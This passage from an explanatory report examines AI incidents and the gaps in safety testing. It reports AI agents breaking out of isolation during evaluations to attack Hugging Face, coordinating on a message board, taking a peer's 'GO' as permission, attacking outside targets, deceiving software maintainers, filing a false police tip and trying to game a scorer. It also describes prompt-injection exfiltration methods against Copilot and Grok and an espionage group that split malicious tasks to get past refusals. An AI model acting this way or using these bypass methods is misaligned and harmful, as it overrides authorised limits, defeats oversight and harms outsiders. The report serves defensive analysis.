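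The California act also includes a version of the uplift question. It doesn't count information from a model towards catastrophic risk if people can already get substantially the same information from public sources.

The act counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Neither a fraudster stealing one firm's invoices nor a conversation that ends in one person's death would qualify. A separate California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, but it exempts tools used only for business purposes, which would probably include the email assistant.

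## Cases of harm or exposure caused by outsiders and insiders

A fraudster who steals one firm's invoices does too little damage to count under California's act, but the theft could still appear in a public database of AI incidents. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, groups reports about the same event. As of March 2026, it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same incidents. The OECD runs a separate monitor based on news stories.

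### What the incident counts record

An automatic classification of 988 incidents, shown in the AI Incident Database, lists AI as the main cause of 699 (71%) and people as the main cause of 281 (28%). It labels 560 (57%) as unintentional and 416 (42%) as intentional. MIT's tracker puts the intentional share at about half, and MIT's timeline shows that share rising every year from 2021 to 2025.

These labels don't help much in deciding which attackers to test for. Only 289 of the 988 incidents have a main cause other than AI, so at least 127 of the intentional ones must be labeled as caused by AI. Many of those are presumably scams in which a person used a video generator, because the classification counts "generating harmful content" as something the AI did. The "human" label is no more precise, since it covers users, strangers, employees and developers.

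Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the incidents. Privacy and security together account for only 76, and that includes accidental leaks as well as attacks on AI systems. An operator might conclude that planted instructions are a minor problem compared with deepfakes. But the number of recorded incidents also depends on how often each kind gets reported:

$$R_c = N_c \, p_c \, r_c$$

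Here $N_c$ and $p_c$ are the number of attempts and the success rate from the risk formula, and $r_c$ is the share of successes that reach the database. As an invented example, suppose the database records one in 100 deepfake scams but only one in 10,000 silent mailbox thefts. Then 200 recorded scams would represent 20,000 real ones, and five recorded thefts would represent 50,000. Nobody knows the real values of $r_c$, but they are probably lowest for attacks that victims never notice.

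Even reports from witnesses don't solve this problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that, according to NASA, reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system can't be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. Press coverage is an even weaker source, because editors choose stories that are new or interesting. The rise in intentional incidents could therefore reflect more attacks, more interest in deepfakes, or both.

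The databases also mix harm with the possibility of harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD has a separate category, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. However, a language model decides which category an event belongs in. In August 2026, researchers showed that they could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, leak a user's data. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) labels this an incident and describes the harm as "actual and ongoing", though its sources describe a demonstration. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) does the same for a flaw in Microsoft's assistant, on the grounds that researchers had "actively demonstrated" it.

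Individual cases are better for finding out why something went wrong, but they can't show how often omissions matter either. The cases below are well known because someone suffered harm or a researcher publicised a flaw. Even if every case involved a party that nobody had tested for, most products that never had an incident would also have untested parties, because most benchmarks leave out most parties. Estimating the effect of an omission would require comparing products that had the gap with similar products that didn't, including all those that never had an incident.

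### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using the mail and files an employee can open, is similar to the email assistant in this report's running example. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could steal some of that material by emailing the employee. The attacker needed no account, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, its answer would include a link to an image, with the stolen information in the image's address, and the employee's software would fetch the image automatically.

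This exposure had no known victims. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, a month before it became public, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Aim Security goes further on its *EchoLeak* page, writing that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft's account is more reliable here than a victim's would be, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, while an employee would have seen at most a broken image.

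Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. "Weaponized" is a strong word for a flaw that researchers reported privately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could do, not the damage done.

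Microsoft had already given Copilot three defences against third parties: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a rule that stopped the user's software from loading images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past the classifier by wording the email as a normal business request, past the filter by using a link format it didn't detect, and past the rule by routing the image request through an approved Microsoft service.

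A benchmark of planted instructions might have shown that the model would obey such an email, but it would have missed the other two weaknesses, which were ordinary software bugs. Without those bugs, the attacker would have received nothing automatically. Finding the whole chain required people to attack the finished product and change their approach after each failure. An operator therefore can't tell from a model's good score whether the product built on it leaks.

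The same analysis describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's research tool, which researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in August. An attack would have sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its own network. No evidence of a campaign against real victims has emerged, but such thefts would seldom be reported in the press.

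### The Copilot leak of August 2026

The second Copilot case concerns the consumer version. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that a link could open Copilot and make it carry out an attacker's instruction immediately, as if the user had typed it. If the user had connected a mailbox, Copilot could then read messages and send their contents to the attacker. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the company told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026, and Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft's record also lists the flaw as not exploited.

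Press accounts disagree about which product was affected. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) names Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, while Microsoft's record lists only "Copilot Web". Microsoft's record is the better source, and the difference matters to an operator deciding whether to switch off the business product.

Testing for planted instructions would not have caught the main flaw. The attacker was a third party, but the instruction arrived as a user prompt, so a model that obeys its user would be expected to follow it. The mistake was to let a web address trigger commands on behalf of a logged-in user, which web developers have long known to avoid. Varonis also found a second route, in which a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary. This was a standard indirect prompt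 injection, and a test with hostile pages and a memory feature could have revealed it.

About eight months passed between the report and the fix. During that time, the flaw was harmless only as long as no attacker found it. Microsoft's record credits three people with finding it, including one of its own employees, so an attacker could have found it too.

Varonis had already found two other Copilot flaws that needed only a click on a link. The first affected the consumer version, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The second got past the extra safeguards in the business version's search, according to The Next Web. Fadilpašić (2026) reported three more methods, collectively named ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* on 5 December. Varonis sells products that monitor this kind of access, so it has a reason to look for such flaws and publicise them. Still,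 the run of similar flaws suggests that Microsoft has been fixing individual routes while leaving the assistant with broad access to private data and the ability to send requests to outside sites.

### The Grok leak of August 2026

The Grok demonstration also began with a web page, which contained hidden instructions only in encrypted form, so filters missed them. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and trusted them because the readable text came from that tool. It then sent the user's information to an outside address.

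The amount of data reportedly leaked from Grok has grown as the story has been retold. *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* (Smith) describes a controlled demonstration that exposed the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts from the current conversation. *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) refers to full chat histories, and the OECD's automatic description adds passwords. Whichever account is right, the demonstration had no confirmed victims.

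xAI's response was worse than Microsoft's. Adversa AI, the security company behind the discovery, reported the flaw on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but didn't answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August, according to Cyber Security News, and SC Media wrote on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data. This kind of problem wasn't new to xAI. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who reported similar weaknesses to the company in 2024 and saw xAI close every report as "Informational".

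xAI had also tested for third-party attacks. The table compares results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Where there are two figures for Grok 4.1, the first is for the version that reasons before answering. The Grok 4.20 figures are for its single-agent mode.

| Test | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions obeyed (AgentDojo) | 5%, 1% | 33% |
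| Harmful tasks accepted from the user (AgentHarm) | 14%, 4% | 30% |
| Single harmful requests answered, with a jailbreak in the standing instructions | 2%, 0% | 0% |
| Misuse scenarios in which Grok cooperated, with altered standing instructions | 20% | 32% |

About one in three AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the April model, and xAI released it anyway. The test setup may have changed between the two cards, so the increase is uncertain, but 33% is high either way. Adversa ran its demonstration on a later model, Grok 4.5 Fast. xAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) in July, six weeks after Adversa's report. The card's contents page lists jailbreaks, self-harm and weapons, but has no heading for prompt injection.

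Leaving third parties out of evaluations doesn't explain this case very well, because a test that included them had already produced a clear warning. AgentDojo's stock attacks might have missed the encryption trick, which is one reason NIST recommends adaptive tests, but a company can act on a 33% failure rate without knowing every trick. The remaining failure was again in the software design, because Grok could open an address containing private data without asking the user. A confirmation step, or a limit on which addresses it could open, would have made the theft much harder even if the model had followed the page's instructions.

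The same researcher used the technique to make Google's Gemini produce content that its safety rules forbid. The technique therefore led to theft from the user in one product and a jailbreak in another, depending on what the attacker asked for and what the product could do.

### The Nx compromise

Nx, a free tool for building and testing software, has millions of downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen credential to publish malicious versions of it. The maintainers said a flaw in the project's automated workflows had exposed the credential. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but the security company GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 passwords, keys and other secrets that the malware had stolen and posted publicly on the victims' own GitHub accounts.

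The malware also looked for AI coding agents on each computer, including those from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with permission requests switched off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. Some agents carried out the search, while others refused.

To the agent, this request looked like it came from its user. The closest existing test therefore covers harmful requests from users, even though the attacker was a third party. That test would be only a rough guide, because a careful programmer might ask for the same list to move exposed passwords somewhere safer.

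Better AI testing could have made only a small difference here. The malware was already running on the computer with the programmer's privileges when it started an agent, and it collected some credentials by ordinary means. It could also have searched the files without AI, though perhaps less flexibly. The most important failures were the exposed credential and the automatic acceptance of a new version of a familiar package.

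The case suggests adding other software on the same machine to an agent's threat model. A tester can check whether another program can start the agent without a person's knowledge and turn off its safeguards. Running the agent in isolation, as Rehberger and Willison recommend, would help if the malware were also inside the isolated environment, because the programmer's passwords would be elsewhere. It would help much less if the malware ran outside, where it could read everything anyway.

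Some exposures don't involve an attack on a model. In November 2026, the company Claroc found more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, that anyone could open without signing in. Their contents included medical exams and a navy contractor's data, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026). Checking whether the apps Grok helps to build require a password would have detected this, but testing whether Grok obeys strangers would not.

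### The change to Grok's standing instructions

In May 2025, Grok's reply bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Medialternatives' *Chatbot tales*, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies. xAI didn't name the person, but said that the change had got around its review process. It promised to publish the bot's instructions and prevent employees from changing them without review. This points to an insider, but the public has only xAI's account of what happened.

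The incident harmed users by sending them political claims they hadn't asked for, from a bot that many of them used to check facts. Nobody has measured how many people believed the replies.

xAI's later cards include two tests of harmful standing instructions, and they give very different results. Grok 4.20 answered none of the single harmful requests when the standing instructions contained a jailbreak, but it cooperated in 32% of misuse scenarios when testers altered those instructions. Grok 4, the model from the previous summer, had cooperated in 16%. xAI explains the increase as a side effect of following instructions better. An insider would therefore have found the newer model easier to misuse, for the same reason that honest operators found it more useful.

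Neither test would have prevented the May incident, since honest operators also tell chatbots what to say about a topic. The incident was possible because one person could change what a chatbot told the public without anyone else's approval. Software companies usually guard against this by requiring a second person to approve every change.

xAI could still have limited the damage by asking the bot a few hundred everyday questions after every change to the instructions and comparing the answers with those from the day before. Even a small sample should have shown the problem, because the bot was raising the topic in unrelated conversations. The insider might have bypassed this check as well, unless it ran automatically on the live bot.

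Events two months later suggest that the check would have been worth having. On 8 July, Grok started giving what xAI called undesired responses. xAI traced them to particular lines in the bot's instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that it found these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changed. xAI could have run the same experiments before the lines went live. A test would probably have been enough in July, but in May xAI had a more basic need to control who could edit the instructions.

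### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions in each attack.

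The attackers were users, a party that safety tests nearly always include. Anthropic had tested its models before release for hacking ability and for willingness to help with malicious code. But according to its report, the group divided the attacks into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had already found that models comply far more often with neutrally worded requests for technical help than with openly malicious ones. A benchmark of openly malicious requests would have missed most of what this group did.

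The larger mistake would be to assume an unskilled or poorly funded attacker. A study of how much the model helps novices would reveal little about this group, which already had the expertise, had built software to coordinate many copies of the agent, and mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download. The group gained labour from the model. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That raises the number of attempts, $N_c$, in the risk formula, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

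The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, and people had to check its work. Outsiders also can't verify the percentages, because Anthropic published few of the technical details that security companies normally share to help others look for the same attackers. Anthropic also has some interest in the story, since it shows that its models are powerful and its monitoring works.

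Anthropic's 2025 policy did not aim to protect model weights from theft by some state attackers, but this group did not need to steal the weights because ordinary access to the product was enough.

A more realistic test before release would have asked professional hackers to use their own software to spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests. It could well have shown that Claude would help, but it might not have changed the decision to release, because the same abilities help people defend networks. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring how customers used the product, then closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Monitoring can connect requests that look innocent individually, though here it did so only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It also wouldn't stop a group with the same skills and a capable open-weight model.

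## Cases in which ordinary users or the model itself were left out

The group behind the espionage campaign hid its harmful aim by making innocent-looking requests. A threat model that starts from an attacker leaves out users in distress, who have no such aim to hide, and models that attack a stranger's systems during a test, possibly with no malicious person directing them. By 2026, each kind of case had led to lawsuits or official investigations.

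### Users in distress

Suppose an office manager talks to a chatbot every night for six weeks after a divorce. Most of the messages are about sleep, old letters and being a burden to people, and none asks for anything forbidden. The replies are warm, and a grader would pass almost any of them individually. The harm comes from the replies taken together. Each night the chatbot agrees a little more that nobody else understands, and the office manager stops phoning their sister. A test built from malicious requests doesn't include conversations like these, so a model can get a perfect score and still cause this kind of harm.

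The best-known lawsuit about such conversations is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents sued that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

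Some of these claims are compatible. A chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and do serious harm in other replies, and a test that only counted referrals would give it a good score. OpenAI's point about safeguards also shows why the class of user matters. Rewording a request after a refusal is a jailbreak by the usual definition, whether the user wants a phishing email or is a teenager in crisis, but in the teenager's case it is also a sign that the danger is growing.

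On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. So the company had learned that results from short conversations don't carry over to long ones, but about two-thirds of the 210 audited benchmarks use a single question and answer.

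Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

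The states object to how OpenAI described the product, so the scope of the company's tests could matter in court. If a company calls a chatbot safe after testing only short conversations, without saying that it left out longer ones, parents miss a warning that disclosure would at least have given them.

Like incident counts, lawsuits don't show how common the harm is. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Most would presumably have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may help some of them, but even a low rate of bad replies would affect many people.

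### Tests with simulated users

The same 2025 post reported a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

OpenAI's system cards now include tests in which another model plays the user. Older tests used scripted conversations, and graders looked only at the last reply. In the newer tests, the simulated user responds to what the model says, and graders check every reply. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three.

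Another set of tests in the card uses conversations where no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI runs these tests with and without a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. The safeguard is useful for someone who opens a new chat every night, because the model may otherwise have no record of the previous night's chat.

The simulated-user tests report the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policies, which can make a serious problem look small. Suppose 99% of replies are acceptable. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with 100 replies would be

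$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Failures probably cluster in fewer conversations, which would go much worse. A score of 99% could even mean that 99 of 100 conversations were faultless and every reply in the other one was harmful. An operator would learn more from the share of conversations that contain a seriously harmful reply, broken down by conversation length.

OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose cases that earlier models handled badly. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating harm. They also score replies to simulated users, so they can't measure effects on real people, such as losing sleep or dropping out of school. Measuring such effects would require following real people over time, and it would be unethical to assign someone in crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse.

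### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety evaluation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. Many copies ran as separate agents, each in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, then used exposed passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face.

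The dates below are mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they let it continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
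| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish, but it didn't yet identify whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

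The daily totals in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* add up to about 17,600 actions. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that other people download. Investigators found no bulk theft in the logs they reviewed, but Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove that nothing else left the company.

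### Why the agents did it

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and concluded, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the models' attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours, the models had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of solving a task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. This conclusion differs slightly from the usual explanation, that the models broke in to steal the answers, and from OpenAI's, that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

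OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this without improving their scores.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the independent investigators' report, and the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. Their account of the agents' motive still seems credible, because it draws on the agents' written reasoning as well as their messages, and OpenAI's post also describes agents that kept attacking after they had the codes.

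A tester who asked only whether the model wanted to harm anyone would have missed this risk. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, some of which may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. The office manager might ask the email assistant to find the signed copy of a contract that nobody signed. The safe response is to report that it can't be found, but most tests of ability give no credit for stopping.

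### What OpenAI's threat model left out

According to OpenAI's technical report, the test environment had controls against unauthorised network activity, which balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI’s understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI had therefore considered the model itself as a threat and identified roughly the right channel, but it underestimated what the agents could find out and what resources they would have.

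The resources grew because the agents pooled their work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, to get information for the group. When agents share their work, a trick that one discovers is immediately available to the others, so an evaluation that runs one agent at a time can't measure the effect of pooling.

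The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI described one case in which an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. This is close to an indirect prompt injection, because the agent followed an instruction from a source with no authority, but here the source was another agent in the same company's test. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

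The largest omission was probably the risk from the evaluation itself. OpenAI turned off safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. It was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In early experiments after the incident, the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

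This is a reason not to apply the incident directly to OpenAI's products. It also means OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its customers' use of the model than on its own tests. An agent that might reach the internet can harm outsiders even if the company hasn't released it, so the decision to run such a test needs a threat model too.

OpenAI concludes more broadly that organisations should no longer assume sophisticated hacking requires constant human direction. That is reasonable advice about future attackers, but the alert on 27 June gave staff a more immediate chance to intervene. They traced it to the right evaluation and decided that the run didn't need to stop. With a better threat model, they might have understood what the activity meant, but they also needed a rule for when to halt a test. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can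 show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Was it an ordinary failure of isolation?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a less dramatic view, arguing that the lasting lessons are old ones, namely to isolate anything that executes code and to limit and monitor the passwords and keys that programs use. On this view, the attack's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods were not. Dubach likewise finds model-only explanations weak, since security, tools and access all affect what a model can do.

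This view explains how the agents got out. They all had access to the same software service, which could reach the internet, and they got past the isolation by combining several flaws in it. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack whatever the agents' motives, and isolation is easier to check than a model's motives. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

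Isolation doesn't explain why so many agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one run, an agent broke into where a reference program was stored, copied the program and got full credit for recreating it. Isolation is also less useful when the agent's job requires access. An email assistant can't work without access to the mailbox, so the model's own restraint matters more there than in a hacking test.

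In response to the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training for models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release.

### A test modelled on the incident

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would do something similar again. It took some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and hid a second copy of the secret code in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. This kind of planted target is called a honeypot. A model passes if it leaves the honeypot alone, even if it fails the real task.

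OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target and attacked a honeypot in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in 0%. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% with maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though it penalises cheating in training generally. If so, Astra's improvement is not only the result of memorising the test.

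Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of the honeypot runs, which implies at least 400 runs. With no attacks in that many runs, the calculation used earlier for clean results would put its true attack rate below about 0.75%. But the runs used only two planted services, so a model that had learned to leave those two kinds of service alone would score the same as one that respected every boundary. OpenAI says in the card that the result is limited evidence about other tasks.

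AISI's test of the same model had a very different result. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the internet, so nobody was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. It invented identities to deceive the programmers who maintained that software, and sometimes made useful contributions to win their trust.

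When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). This suggests that operators benefit from writing down what an agent may not touch, though nobody can list every boundary in advance. Astra often asked for permission before taking certain actions but sometimes went ahead when the only replies were automated, so operators who rely on an agent to ask also need someone available to answer.

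The result depends on which boundary a test uses. In the table, Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's test but better on all of OpenAI's.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking infrastructure outside the task | 48% or 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| Message board from other agents | Following its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
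| Access warning at work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Office and browser tasks, default settings | Unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI's simulated hacking exercise | Attacking outside targets | Lower than Astra | 12% |

A test modelled on one incident doesn't cover the whole class of such incidents. It is useful for showing whether a new model would repeat much the same behaviour, but the same model can score 0% on one boundary and 12% or 19% on another. AISI also based its test on incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects. An operator would choose Astra after seeing only the honeypot result, but Sol after seeing only AISI's.

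The office and browser tasks are probably the best guide for the email assistant, because they include email and the failures include sending private data to outsiders and destroying files. The tasks are deliberately tricky, so the 3.0% figure doesn't predict how often failures would occur in everyday use. At the default settings, neither model took a destructive action like the one in Rescorla's example, where an agent tried to delete its user's messages. But Astra leaked data in 4.5% of cases, even with instructions about when to ask for approval. An operator could reasonably let it sort mail but require a person to approve anything it sends outside the firm.

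Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which could make them behave better than they would in real use. It could also make them behave worse, as AISI notes of Astra's attacks.

Besides running these tests, OpenAI released Astra with monitoring of every external use that involves tools. Monitoring doesn't require a tester to guess the next incident, but it can still miss things. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it had respected restrictions better in the company's own tests, so any gaps in those tests matter more.

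### Unintended actions at AISI and Anthropic

The behaviour in AISI's simulation had already occurred on the real internet, with another company's model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own hacking tests. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters for the test. According to the technical paper, which Willison quotes, there were 19 such actions across 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to help with its attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

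The agents in the AISI case didn't have to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access. The case therefore differs from the Hugging Face incident, which can be viewed as a failure of isolation. AISI could have prevented the agents' actions by closing the connection, but many products provide the same kind of access.

In October, Anthropic published a similar account of its own models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday work at the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

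In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and was already several months old. Filling in a public form takes no hacking skill, so a test for dangerous capabilities would not have flagged the risk. Developers tend to reserve their strictest precautions for their most capable models, which makes sense for attacks like the one on Hugging Face but not for this case. A tester could easily check for this risk by giving an agent a copy of such a website and a task it can't complete without submitting something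 false.

Cutting off the live internet protects outsiders during Anthropic's tests, but many customers buy agents to use real websites. Those customers need to know how often an agent submits something it shouldn't, and they need a way to discover such submissions in less than two months.
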